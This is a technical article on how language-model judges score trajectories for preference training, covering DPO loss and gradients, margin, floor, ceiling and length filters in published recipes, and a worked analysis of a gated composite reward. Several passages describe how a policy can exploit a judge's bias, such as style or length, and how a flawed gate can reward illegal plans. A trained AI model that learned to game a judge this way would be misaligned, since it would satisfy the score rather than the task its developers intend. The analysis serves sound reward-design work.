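# Language models as judges for preference training: bias and noise, margin filtering, and gated composite rewards

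## How a judge's scores become training data

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks the way they want. Preference training, a widely used method for this later stage, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled to show which is better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In early systems human annotators supplied the labels, which was slow and expensive. Since about 2022, many developers have used a second language model to label the pairs, which is faster and cheaper.

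Researchers call a language model in this role a judge. The model being trained is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, which is just the answer for a chatbot but includes the plan and every tool call for an agent. A judge stronger than the policy is called a teacher, and it may supply example answers as well as scores.

### The procedure in outline

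1. Sample several trajectories for each prompt, from the policy itself or from a pool of other models.
2. Score them. The judge's score may stand alone, or the developer may combine it with a validity gate (a pass/fail check that cancels credit when a trajectory breaks a hard rule) and an overhead penalty (a deduction for steps, tool calls, tokens or other resources). The result is a composite reward, and the whole scoring procedure is the critic.
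3. Form preference pairs. Of two trajectories for one prompt, the better-scored is "chosen" and the other "rejected".
4. Discard pairs whose score margin, the gap between the critic's two scores, is zero or falls below a margin threshold.
5. Train the policy on the remaining pairs, typically with direct preference optimization (DPO). Iterative versions then return to step 1 with the new policy.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a simple version with no gate and no penalty in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their policy was Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, after some initial fine-tuning. They sampled four answers to each new prompt, and the same model judged each answer, awarding up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the scores varied between samples, they averaged three per answer. They used the highest-scoring answer as the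 chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and dropped the pair if the two scores were equal. Each prompt therefore required twelve judge calls and yielded at most one pair. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

Some other teams keep only pairs with a large score margin, as Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) did when they re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. Others don't need a judge to rank the responses. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a teacher's verified answer as the chosen response and a verified failure as the rejected one.

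### Where the procedure came from

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, used a language model to label 182,831 pairs of responses for harmlessness. The model received each pair as a multiple-choice question with one of 16 written principles, and its probabilities for the two options became the label. The team then trained a separate preference model on these labels, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, and used reinforcement learning to make the policy score well under the preference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning.

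Later that year, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) released a public set of judge scores covering 63,967 prompts. Each prompt had four answers from a pool of 17 models, and OpenAI's GPT-4 rated each answer on four aspects of quality. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) paired the answer with the highest mean score with one of the other three, chosen at random, and used the pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. The model scored 7.34 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, against 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench, so the same model supplied both the training scores and the test scores. In 2024, self-rewarding training replaced the outside judge with the model being trained. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO is still in use, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes it for two new models.

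### Scoring one output or comparing two

A judge can score each trajectory separately (pointwise judging), pick the better of two (pairwise), or rank or score a whole list at once (listwise). *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) uses the same three names.

Pointwise judging of N trajectories takes N calls, or a small multiple of N if the developer averages repeated verdicts. Comparing every pair takes N(N−1)/2 calls, and twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders, a common precaution against favoring one position. With both orders, four trajectories take 12 calls and sixteen take 240, compared with 4 and 16 for pointwise judging. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes sorting methods that need fewer comparisons, on the order of N log N, or on the order of N with a fixed number of passes. The pipeline in *From Weights to Words* (2026) makes about 30 comparisons per option, or roughly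 30N calls. It keeps only the verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped, then fits numerical scores to the wins and losses. The reason for the extra calls is that a judge's numerical scale drifts from one item to the next, and direct comparisons are less affected by that drift.

Pointwise scores also tie very often. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs both by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. The judge used only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100, and 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% under direct comparison. When it did prefer one response, it agreed with the reference labels 75.2% of the time pointwise and 81.1% pairwise. In 3,662 pairs, the pointwise scores tied although the reference labels differed. Direct comparison produced a winner for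 nearly all of these and got 78.5% right. A recipe that discards pointwise ties therefore loses many preferences that the same judge could have supplied by direct comparison.

The recovered pairs vary in quality. In Landesberg's data, direct comparison was 94.1% accurate where the reference gap was large but only 66.3% accurate where it was small. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges who are forced to choose will name a winner even when their own pointwise scores barely differ. A pairwise verdict alone shows which response won but not by how much, so a developer who wants to filter by margin must fit scores to many comparisons or extract the judge's confidence.

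Cui and colleagues used listwise scoring, putting all four answers into one query so that GPT-4 would apply one standard to them. A reward model (a model trained to predict preference scores) that learned from these ratings matched human choices on one test set 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% when part of its training data came from overall ratings of answers judged separately. But the joint ratings also split quality into four aspects, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two changes helped.

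### From an order to a loss

DPO rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, the probability that trajectory $y_1$ beats trajectory $y_2$ on prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r$ is an underlying quality score that nobody observes directly, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A quality gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it.

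The derivation of DPO starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on preferences. The policy should earn a high $r$, minus a charge for drifting away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ for that goal has a known form, the reference probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and one can solve that form for the score:

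$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, is hopeless to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone and so cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two models can report. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, with $y_w$ for the chosen trajectory and $y_l$ for the rejected one, gives the loss for one pair:

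$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[d(y_w) - d(y_l)\big], \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $d(y)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of $y$ relative to the reference model. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. $m$ is the implicit margin, which *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) uses as a measurement. A positive value means that the policy has widened the gap between chosen and rejected relative to the reference model, and zero means that the gap is unchanged. Unlike the score margin, which comes from the critic and stays fixed once the pair is scored, the implicit margin comes from the policy's own probabilities and changes throughout training.

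Zephyr and the self-rewarding runs both use $\beta = 0.1$. If, partway through training, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen from −50 under the reference model to −48 under the policy, and the rejected answer's has fallen from −45 to −49, the implicit margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−4)) = 0.6. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, the loss is about 0.44, down from 0.69 at the start, when the margin was 0. The loss depends on how much the policy has changed the relative probability of the two answers, not on the final ratio. Under the reference model, the rejected answer was about 150 times as likely as the chosen one, and under the policy, the chosen answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one.

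### What survives the pairing

The critic's scores do not appear in that loss. They determine only whether a pair enters the data and which trajectory is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. Two critics that produce the same pairs therefore give the policy the same training, even if their scores differ.

The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each parameter update, shows how much each pair counts:

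$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen trajectory more likely and the rejected one less so. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. At the first update the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit margin is zero and every weight is σ(0) = one half. A pair that the judge scored 5 against 1 gets the same weight as a pair it scored 3.3 against 3.0. The bracket differs from pair to pair because the texts differ, not because the scores do. As training goes on, the weights spread out according to the implicit margin, and in the example above the pair's weight has dropped to about 0.35. A pair's weight falls if the policy already orders the pair as labeled and rises if the policy orders it the other way, even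 when the label is the judge's mistake.

If the selection rule pairs the highest-scored trajectory with the lowest, doubling every score produces the same training set. A margin threshold makes the scale matter, but only for whether a pair is kept. A half-point overhead penalty doesn't affect a pair whose better member leads by two points, unless it pushes the pair across the threshold or changes which trajectories the rule selects.

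Reinforcement learning treats the same scores differently. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, each trajectory contributes its reward times the gradient of its log-probability. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, break policy-gradient and preference-optimization updates into pairs and compare the coefficients. The policy-gradient coefficient grows with the reward gap, while plain preference optimization gives every pair the same explicit constant, so gaps of 0.01 and 10 produce the same preference signal. If we subtract the mean reward of the two samples, as is usual, the judge scores above give coefficients of +2 and −2 for the 5-against-1 pair and +0.15 and −0.15 for the 3.3-against-3.0 pair.

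This contrast does not always hold. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of responses per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. With a group of two, this turns both pairs above into +1 and −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) both find that groups of two preserve only the order of the rewards. Larger groups also lose the overall scale of the rewards but keep their relative spacing, so one excellent answer among three poor ones is reinforced more strongly than one that barely beats the next best. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) shows that this dependence on the rest of the group makes GRPO's objective different from DPO's, however it is rewritten.

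Preference training can also use the size of the score gap. Bai and colleagues kept the judge's probabilities as soft labels for their preference model and found that these worked much better than hard zeros and ones, at least when the judge answered without first reasoning in writing. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests versions of DPO that include the UltraFeedback score gap in the loss. Zhang and colleagues weighted each pair by its gap, which beat the unweighted version on routing and packing problems, but their rewards were exact. A judge's gap is partly error, so weighting by it would amplify the error along with the signal.

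### Kinds of evidence

Published recipes describe what a team did and how well the finished model performed. Over the self-rewarding rounds, for example, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. This is decent evidence that the whole loop worked for one model, but almost no evidence about whether averaging three verdicts mattered. Formal analysis can derive the exact effect of a single part, such as a gate or a threshold, but only under assumptions about judges' errors that may not hold for real judges.

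Audits compare a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of outputs with reference labels or with its own verdicts on a second try. They measure error rates well but not what a policy learns from the errors, and Landesberg explicitly leaves training dynamics out of scope. Controlled training experiments measure what the policy learns by changing one component and training again. Cai and colleagues varied only the source of rejected answers, keeping the prompts, chosen answers, starting model and training budget fixed. Using unit tests and answer checkers to score the results, they found that students with 7 to 72 billion parameters did better when trained on rejected answers from smaller models than on rejected answers of their own. Many other experiments instead use a language model for the final evaluation. If that model shares a bias with the training judge, a policy that has only learned the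 bias will look improved.

Much of the experimental work on gates and penalties uses reinforcement learning, and applying its results to DPO requires further justification. For example, doubling a length penalty changes every update in REINFORCE but may leave DPO's training pairs unchanged.

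## What published training recipes do

Published recipes use a margin threshold and other filters to select training pairs from scored trajectories. Some set a minimum score for the chosen answer or a maximum for the rejected one. Others limit length or require several judges to agree.

### LLM-jp-4, step by step

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe two open models from a Japanese project that publishes its whole development process. One has 8 billion parameters and the other 32 billion. The account is detailed enough for another team to repeat the preference stage:

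1. Draw prompts, mostly at random, from the data for supervised fine-tuning, and add a set of safety prompts.
2. Sample four responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 (settings that keep the samples varied).
3. Have gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score each response separately. It rates helpfulness from 1 to 10 or, for the safety prompts, safety from 1 to 5.
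4. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. If several tie for the top, pick one at random. If several tie for the bottom, take up to two of them, which gives two pairs.
5. Keep a helpfulness pair only if the top score is above 6 and the gap is at least 2. Keep a safety pair only if the top score is above 3 and the gap is at least 1.
6. Drop the pair if one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.
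7. Drop pairs in which either sequence exceeds 64,000 tokens or so, and train with DPO for two epochs, with β = 0.5, 256 pairs per batch and a peak learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁷.

This produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger, each built from that model's own responses. The β is five times the value used in Zephyr and the self-rewarding runs, so a pair loses its influence after a much smaller change in the policy. The pair in the earlier example, whose weight had dropped to about 0.35 at β = 0.1, would have a weight of about 0.05 here.

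The project uses only models with open-source licenses to build training data, so it could not use OpenAI's proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama as the judge. The judge it chose, gpt-oss-120b, had also written most of the answers in the fine-tuning data, so the policy had learned to imitate the judge's writing before the judge scored it. If gpt-oss-120b favors its own style, the policy will score higher for imitating that style more closely.

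The judge's instructions include their own small penalty for repetition and filler, and the judge decides how much to deduct. The judge must not lower the rating for brief reasoning, because the models have low, medium and high reasoning settings.

Suppose a prompt asks how a tenant can end a lease early. The four responses score 9, 8, 6 and 4, and their final answers have 420, 300, 310 and 250 tokens, respectively. The recipe pairs the response that scored 9 with the one that scored 4. The pair passes both score rules because the top score is above 6 and the gap is 5. But the higher-scoring answer is 1.68 times as long as the other, so the pair fails the length rule and the prompt adds no training data.

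Three other pairs would have passed every test: 8 against 4 (a gap of 4 and a length ratio of 1.2), 9 against 6 (a gap of 3 and a ratio of 1.35) and 8 against 6 (a gap of 2 and a ratio of 1.03). The recipe doesn't test them because it selects the pair before filtering. If the third response had scored 4 instead of 6, it would have tied for the lowest score, and the recipe would have formed two pairs and kept the one with the 310-token answer. A team short of data could change the recipe to search all six pairs for the widest gap that passes the length test.

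The length rule limits how much the two answers in a pair can differ in length, but not which one is longer. If the judge favors longer answers, every chosen answer could be 40% longer than the rejected one and every pair would still pass. The rule also covers only the final answers, while the loss sums log-probabilities over the entire response, including the reasoning. A pair can therefore have answers of similar length but very different amounts of reasoning.

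### Minimum and maximum scores

A margin threshold depends only on the difference between two scores, not on how high or low the scores are. The four invented pairs below, scored from 0 to 1, show how much this matters.

| Chosen, rejected | Gap of at least 0.2 | Same gap, and chosen at least 0.7 | Chosen at least 0.7, rejected below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.30 | keep | keep | keep |
| 0.45, 0.15 | keep | drop | drop |
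| 0.95, 0.74 | keep | keep | drop |
| 0.72, 0.68 | drop | drop | keep |

The pair scored 0.45 and 0.15 consists of two poor answers, and training on it can push the policy toward an answer no user would want. A minimum score, or floor, for the chosen answer removes this pair.

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried to make an existing model safer without changing its weights by training a short prefix that goes in front of every prompt. They took the chosen responses from a safer reference model and the rejected ones from the original. For toxicity, they sampled 25 responses per prompt from each model and scored them with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. The chosen response was the safer model's least toxic one and had to score no more than 0.5, a requirement they call an acceptable-winner filter. The rejected response had to score more than 0.3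 higher. They explain that with the margin alone, a response at 0.60 could have been chosen over one at 0.95, and the model would have learned to prefer a toxic answer to a more toxic one.

The recipe's general margin formula uses the absolute difference between the two scores, so taken literally, it would accept a pair in which the "safer" response scored 0.45 and the rejected one 0.10. Anyone repeating the recipe should use the signed difference.

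However, a floor also removes every prompt on which the policy's best answer is still weak. Under the LLM-jp-4 rules, four answers scoring 6, 4, 3 and 1 yield no pair, although their order is clear and the policy has a lot of room to improve on that prompt. I know of no general argument that settles this trade-off.

Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, chose a compromise in which a weaker chosen answer needs a wider lead. They trained small models to transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. Each of 23,726 pages had five candidate transcriptions, four from fine-tuned models and one reference. A large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored each candidate from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, precision, formatting and adherence to the required output structure, and the team averaged the four scores. They had also tried a second judge, Gemma 3 27B, but dropped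 it after people compared the two judges' scores and explanations. They then formed all ten possible pairs per page and applied these rules:

- If both candidates score below 800, discard the pair.
- If the better one scores from 800 up to 900, keep the pair only if the gap is at least 400.
- If the better one scores 900 or more, keep the pair only if the gap is at least 200.

If a page's candidate transcriptions score 980, 940, 700, 650 and 300, a 200-point margin alone would keep eight of the ten pairs, including two whose chosen transcription scores only 700 or 650. The tiered rules drop those two and keep six. Pairing only the highest with the lowest would give one pair. On the real data, the rules and some further quality checks kept 49,170 of 237,260 pairs, or about two per page. Because the tiers have strict cutoffs, a pair scoring 900 and 600 passes but one scoring 899 and 599 fails,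 even though the gap is the same.

The pair at 0.95 and 0.74 has the opposite problem, because both answers are good and training lowers the relative probability of one of them. A maximum score, or ceiling, for the rejected answer prevents this. CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), applies a single threshold to both answers. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, averaging over qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The chosen answer must reach the threshold, which is 0.7 in most of the paper's examples, and the rejected answer must fall below it.

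CuratorKIT drops a pair when the rejected answer is too good, because rewriting the chosen answer would not create the missing contrast. When the chosen answer is too weak, an optional step has the generating model rewrite it to improve its lowest-scoring quality, leaving the rejected answer unchanged. The judge then scores the new version.

This two-sided rule requires no minimum gap between the scores, so it accepts a pair scored 0.72 and 0.68, where a small error by the judge could have reversed the order. It also rejects a pair scored 1.00 and 0.71, even though that preference is much clearer. A developer who wants a clear preference between a good answer and a bad one needs both the two-sided threshold and a margin. Arif and colleagues used a cruder two-sided test for harmful requests, keeping a pair only if LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, labeled the chosen response safe and the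 rejected one unsafe.

LLM-jp-4 sets no maximum score for rejected answers, which matters most for its safety pairs. On the judge's scale, a 5 means the answer is fully safe, and a 4 means it has no safety violations but has minor issues of another kind. A pair scored 5 against 4 passes both rules, so some of the "safety" pairs may teach general answer quality rather than safety. Requiring the rejected answer to score 2 or less, the range for safety violations, would fix this but leave fewer pairs.

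### Agreement, outliers and near-copies

Another way to avoid doubtful labels is to use more than one judge. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), which builds training data for questions about European financial regulation, had three judges separately score two answers to each of 2,134 questions. Each judge's overall score was the mean of four ratings. The paper kept a pair only if all three judges preferred the same answer and at least one scored it higher by 1.5 or more. The judges agreed on 858 questions, and 359 of those also met the 1.5 threshold, so about five questions in six yielded no pair. Requiring agreement protects against one judge's quirks and much of its random error, but not against a bias that all three share.

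Most recipes treat a larger margin as better, but *P²-DPO* (2026) also removes the largest ones. It keeps pairs in the central 95% of the margin distribution, from −0.174 to 0.208, on the grounds that the model learns less from extreme pairs. Because the margin can be negative, something other than the score behind it must have determined which response was chosen. Cardoso and colleagues considered a maximum margin but decided against it, arguing that pairs with a very good and a very bad transcription carry a useful signal and that DPO's β already limits their effect. *P²-DPO* also caps perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, at 2.50 for both responses. This removes almost no pairs, since 99.9% of the original 5,733 were already at or below 2.48.

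Some faults appear only when the two answers in a pair are compared. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) drops pairs whose two texts are at least 90% similar by a standard string comparison, and requires at least 10 tokens in each response. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rate a 15% sample of pairs from 1 to 5 on four points: whether the chosen response is correct, whether the rejected one is clearly wrong, how distinct the two are and how realistic the scenario is. A pair passes if both judges vote to keep it and all eight ratings are at least 3. This kind of check can catch a pair that has a large score gap but trains the wrong behavior, though this recipe applies it only to the sample.

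### Opposite rules about length

LLM-jp-4 limits length differences to keep the policy from learning that longer is better. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead required the chosen response to be longer than the rejected one. They scored four candidates per prompt on a composite of judge ratings, language and length, checked that the chosen response was eligible, and required a score gap of at least 1.0.

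Supervised fine-tuning on scarce Cantonese data had cut the larger model's reasoning to about a tenth of its earlier length, and the smaller model often left its reasoning block empty. Preferring longer responses works against both faults, which helps explain the choice. For a model without these faults, the same rule would be risky, because length alone predicts every label in the data and the policy could reduce its loss just by writing more.

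The table sets the main selection rules side by side. A dash means that the recipe states no such rule.

| Recipe | Scorer | Minimum gap | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, helpfulness | gpt-oss-120b, 1–10 | 2 | above 6 | – | ratio at most 1.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, safety | gpt-oss-120b, 1–5 | 1 | above 3 | – | ratio at most 1.5 |
| Arif and colleagues, toxicity | Perspective API, lower is better | more than 0.3 | at most 0.5 | – | – |
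| Arif and colleagues, harmful requests | LlamaGuard-3, safe or unsafe | – | safe | unsafe | – |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | any judge, 0–1 | – | at least 0.7 | below 0.7 | – |
| Cardoso and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-235B, 0–1,000 | 200, or 400 if the better score is below 900 | at least 800 | – | – |
| *FinRegQA-EU* | three judges, all in agreement | 1.5 for at least one judge | – | – | – |
| Cheng and colleagues | composite score | 1.0 | eligibility check | – | chosen must be longer |

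The thresholds don't transfer from one row to another. A gap of 2 on a 1-to-10 scale and a gap of 200 on a 0-to-1,000 scale cover similar shares of their ranges (22% and 20%), but one judge may spread its scores over the whole scale while another puts nearly all of them in the top quarter. Before borrowing a threshold, a team should check its own judge's score distribution and the share of pairs the threshold would keep.

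### How far the results support the rules

As with the self-rewarding runs, the published results rarely isolate the effect of a single rule. Liu and colleagues tested their choice of data for an earlier training stage with 16 configurations, but they report no such experiment for the preference rules and evaluate only the finished models. Those models performed much better than the project's previous generation, but almost everything else about their training had changed too. The CuratorKIT paper documents software and reports no model training.

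Cheng and colleagues evaluated their models after every stage, so the effect of DPO can be separated from the effects of the other stages. DPO restored the reasoning block, especially in the 8-billion-parameter model, but recovered only part of the benchmark performance lost during fine-tuning. A later stage of reinforcement learning recovered most of the rest.

Arif and colleagues compared fine-tuning alone, DPO alone and the two together. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent, while the combination was both safer and fluent. These results concern the training stages, not the filters. As with Zephyr, the evaluation used the same scorer as the data selection. For harmful requests, they used LlamaGuard-3 both to select the pairs and to measure the outcome, and unsafe responses fell from about 70% to zero.

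Cardoso and colleagues have the most informative before-and-after comparison, because they measured the outcome without a judge. They scored transcriptions by their textual overlap with a reference and counted the pages on which a model fell into endless repetition. They had deliberately kept such loops as rejected examples. Adding DPO reduced the loops in all five models they tested:

| Starting model | Pages with loops, before and after DPO | Transcription score, before and after DPO |
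|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.01% → 0.40% | 0.928 → 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 1.61% → 0.20% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.61% → 1.01% | 0.904 → 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.23% → 1.41% | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.13% → 4.03% | 0.640 → 0.654 |

The benchmark has 496 pages, so the drop for Nanonets is from eight pages to one, and for olmOCR from five to two. The drop for Gemma, from 80 pages to 20, is much harder to attribute to chance, and the consistent direction across five models is also some evidence of a real effect. Transcription quality barely changed in most of the models and fell in one. The most natural explanation is that the policy learned to avoid loops because many of the rejected examples contained them. A flat 200-point margin would have kept many of the same examples, and we cannot tell from the comparison whether the 800- and 900-point tiers added any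 benefit.

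## Formal analysis of gated composite rewards

Anyone can work out on paper how a scoring formula will rank trajectories, without running a training experiment. This is especially useful when a critic combines a judge's score with a gate and a penalty, because terms that look sensible separately can produce strange rankings together.

*DynaGraph* (Guo, Zheng et al., 2026) gives a complete reward formula. Its system answers hard questions by splitting them into subtasks. A planner, which is the policy, builds a graph in which each node is a subtask and each edge passes a result between subtasks. It assigns each node to one of three experts: factual retrieval, logical deduction or writing. The planner and the experts share one 8-billion-parameter model and differ only in small sets of added weights. Each expert returns its confidence along with its result. When confidence is too low or an expert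 returns an error, execution stops, and the planner either inserts a patch node or replaces the rest of the branch.

Guo and colleagues train the planner by sampling several trajectories per question, scoring them with the critic, and running DPO on pairs whose scores differ by at least a margin ε. They use GPT-5 as the teacher only during training.

### The three terms

The score of a trajectory $\tau$ is

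$$R(\tau) = \Big(\prod_{v \in \tau} \mathbb{I}_{\text{leg}}(v)\Big)\,\Phi_{\text{task}}(\tau) \;-\; \lambda \log\big(1 + |V_\tau| + \gamma\eta\big).$$

$\Phi_{\text{task}}$ is the teacher's score for the task. If a question has a known answer, the score depends on whether the draft matches it. For open-ended questions, the score is the share of the draft's statements that the retrieved evidence supports, with a heavy deduction for unsupported ones.

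The product is the validity gate. Each $\mathbb{I}_{\text{leg}}(v)$ is 1 if node $v$ is legal and 0 if not, so one illegal node makes the whole product zero. A plan is illegal if its subtasks depend on each other in a circle or if it gives a subtask to the wrong kind of expert.

The last term is the overhead penalty, where $|V_\tau|$ is the number of nodes, $\eta$ is the number of reconstructions, $\gamma$ sets how many nodes a reconstruction counts as, and $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty. Guo and colleagues define $\eta$ as the number of times execution stopped, so it includes small patches as well as rebuilt branches. With $\gamma = 1$, a patch therefore adds the same penalty as two nodes, one for the node it adds and one for the stop that caused it. Some stops don't result from planner errors, because an expert that reports low confidence in a good result also triggers one.

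The paper's description of the gate differs from its formula. According to the description, an illegal action nullifies the trajectory's score, but in the formula it cancels only the task term and the overhead penalty remains.

### Why the penalty is logarithmic

Guo and colleagues want to let a plan grow when the task requires it while discouraging redundant steps. The penalty is logarithmic, so each additional node adds less to it than the one before. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.161 for a plan with four nodes and no reconstructions. A fifth node adds 0.018, and a twentieth adds 0.005.

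The logarithm keeps the penalty from overwhelming the task score. A linear penalty that also equaled 0.161 at four nodes would cancel the full reward for a correct answer at 25 nodes, while the logarithmic penalty would cancel it only at about 22,000 nodes.

The drawback is that the logarithm is steepest for small plans, so it penalizes adding a useful check to a four-node plan nearly four times as much as adding a redundant step to a 19-node plan. A penalty that starts only above a set size would allow reasonable growth more directly. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a penalty for a model that transcribes document pages. It stays at zero until the output is 30% longer than the reference (or 250 characters longer, for short pages), then rises linearly to a maximum. Once a penalty reaches its maximum, further length does not increase it, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026)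 notes for its capped penalty on reasoning tokens. Two equally good trajectories that both reach the cap would therefore tie and form no preference pair.

### A worked example

Guo and colleagues give no values for λ, γ or ε, so the calculations below use assumed values of λ = 0.1 and γ = 1, with a task score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Plan | Nodes | Reconstructions | Gated task score | Penalty | Total |
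|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short success | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.161 | 0.839 |
| Long success | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.248 | 0.752 |
| Illegal plan | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.161 | −0.161 |
| Long failure (legal) | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.248 | −0.248 |

Once the gate removes the illegal plan's task score, that plan is scored like any other failure, and it outscores the legal failed plan because it is smaller. If the two form a pair, DPO will make the illegal plan more likely relative to the legal one.

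The four plans form six possible pairs. Four of them set a success against a failure or an illegal plan, with gaps between 0.91 and 1.09. The other two have much smaller gaps:

- The short success beats the long success by 0.088. This pair teaches economy.
- The illegal plan beats the long failure by 0.088. This pair teaches the planner to break the rules.

At ε = 0.05 both pairs enter the training data, and at ε = 0.1 both drop out. No choice of ε or λ would separate them, because both gaps equal λ ln(12/5). At ε = 0.1, setting λ to zero would leave the same four pairs with the same labels, so the overhead penalty has no effect on this example.

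The inversion affects only legal plans with low task scores. A legal plan with nine nodes and two reconstructions receives a higher reward than the illegal plan once its task score exceeds 0.088. But on questions with a single right answer, every wrong answer may score zero, and the planner will produce many wrong answers on hard questions.

Pair selection also matters. If the developer paired only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring samples for each question, as in the self-rewarding runs, the short success would be paired with the long failure. The illegal plan would not appear in the data, so the planner would learn nothing from it about legality. The inverted pair would appear only when none of the samples succeeded.

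Plan size also determines the ranking when every plan is legal but wrong. The best-scoring failure is an empty plan, which contains no illegal node and has a penalty of λ log 1 = 0. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* describes similar problems, which the team found by testing every reward term on constructed answers before training. For example, an empty output passes a check on reading order because it contains nothing out of order. A penalty for unfinished tables, used alone, would penalize transcribing part of a table more than leaving it out. Scoring an empty plan, an illegal plan and a long failed plan would reveal the problems in the DynaGraph formula within minutes.

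### Where to put the gate

A developer can apply the gate to one term, as in the DynaGraph formula, or to the whole reward. The gate can also be a separate condition that a trajectory must meet to be the chosen member of a pair. The table shows what happens to the illegal plan and the long failure in each case.

| Gate | Illegal plan's score | Chosen member | Gap | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
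| On the task term | −0.161 | illegal plan | 0.088 | keep | drop |
| On the whole reward, illegal = 0 | 0 | illegal plan | 0.248 | keep | keep |
| On the whole reward, illegal = −1 | −1 | long failure | 0.752 | keep | keep |
| On the task term, and the chosen plan must be legal | −0.161 | none | – | drop | drop |

Multiplying the whole reward by the gate, which is the natural reading of Guo and colleagues' text, makes the inversion worse. The illegal plan's reward rises to zero because the gate removes its penalty along with its task score, while the legal failure stays at −0.248. The pair now passes both thresholds. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) identifies the same fault in robotics. When a violated constraint scales down the entire reward, it scales down the penalties too. The paper fixes this by making every reward term non-negative.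 The same fault could affect DynaGraph's task term if the deduction for unsupported statements can make it negative, because an illegal plan would then avoid that deduction.

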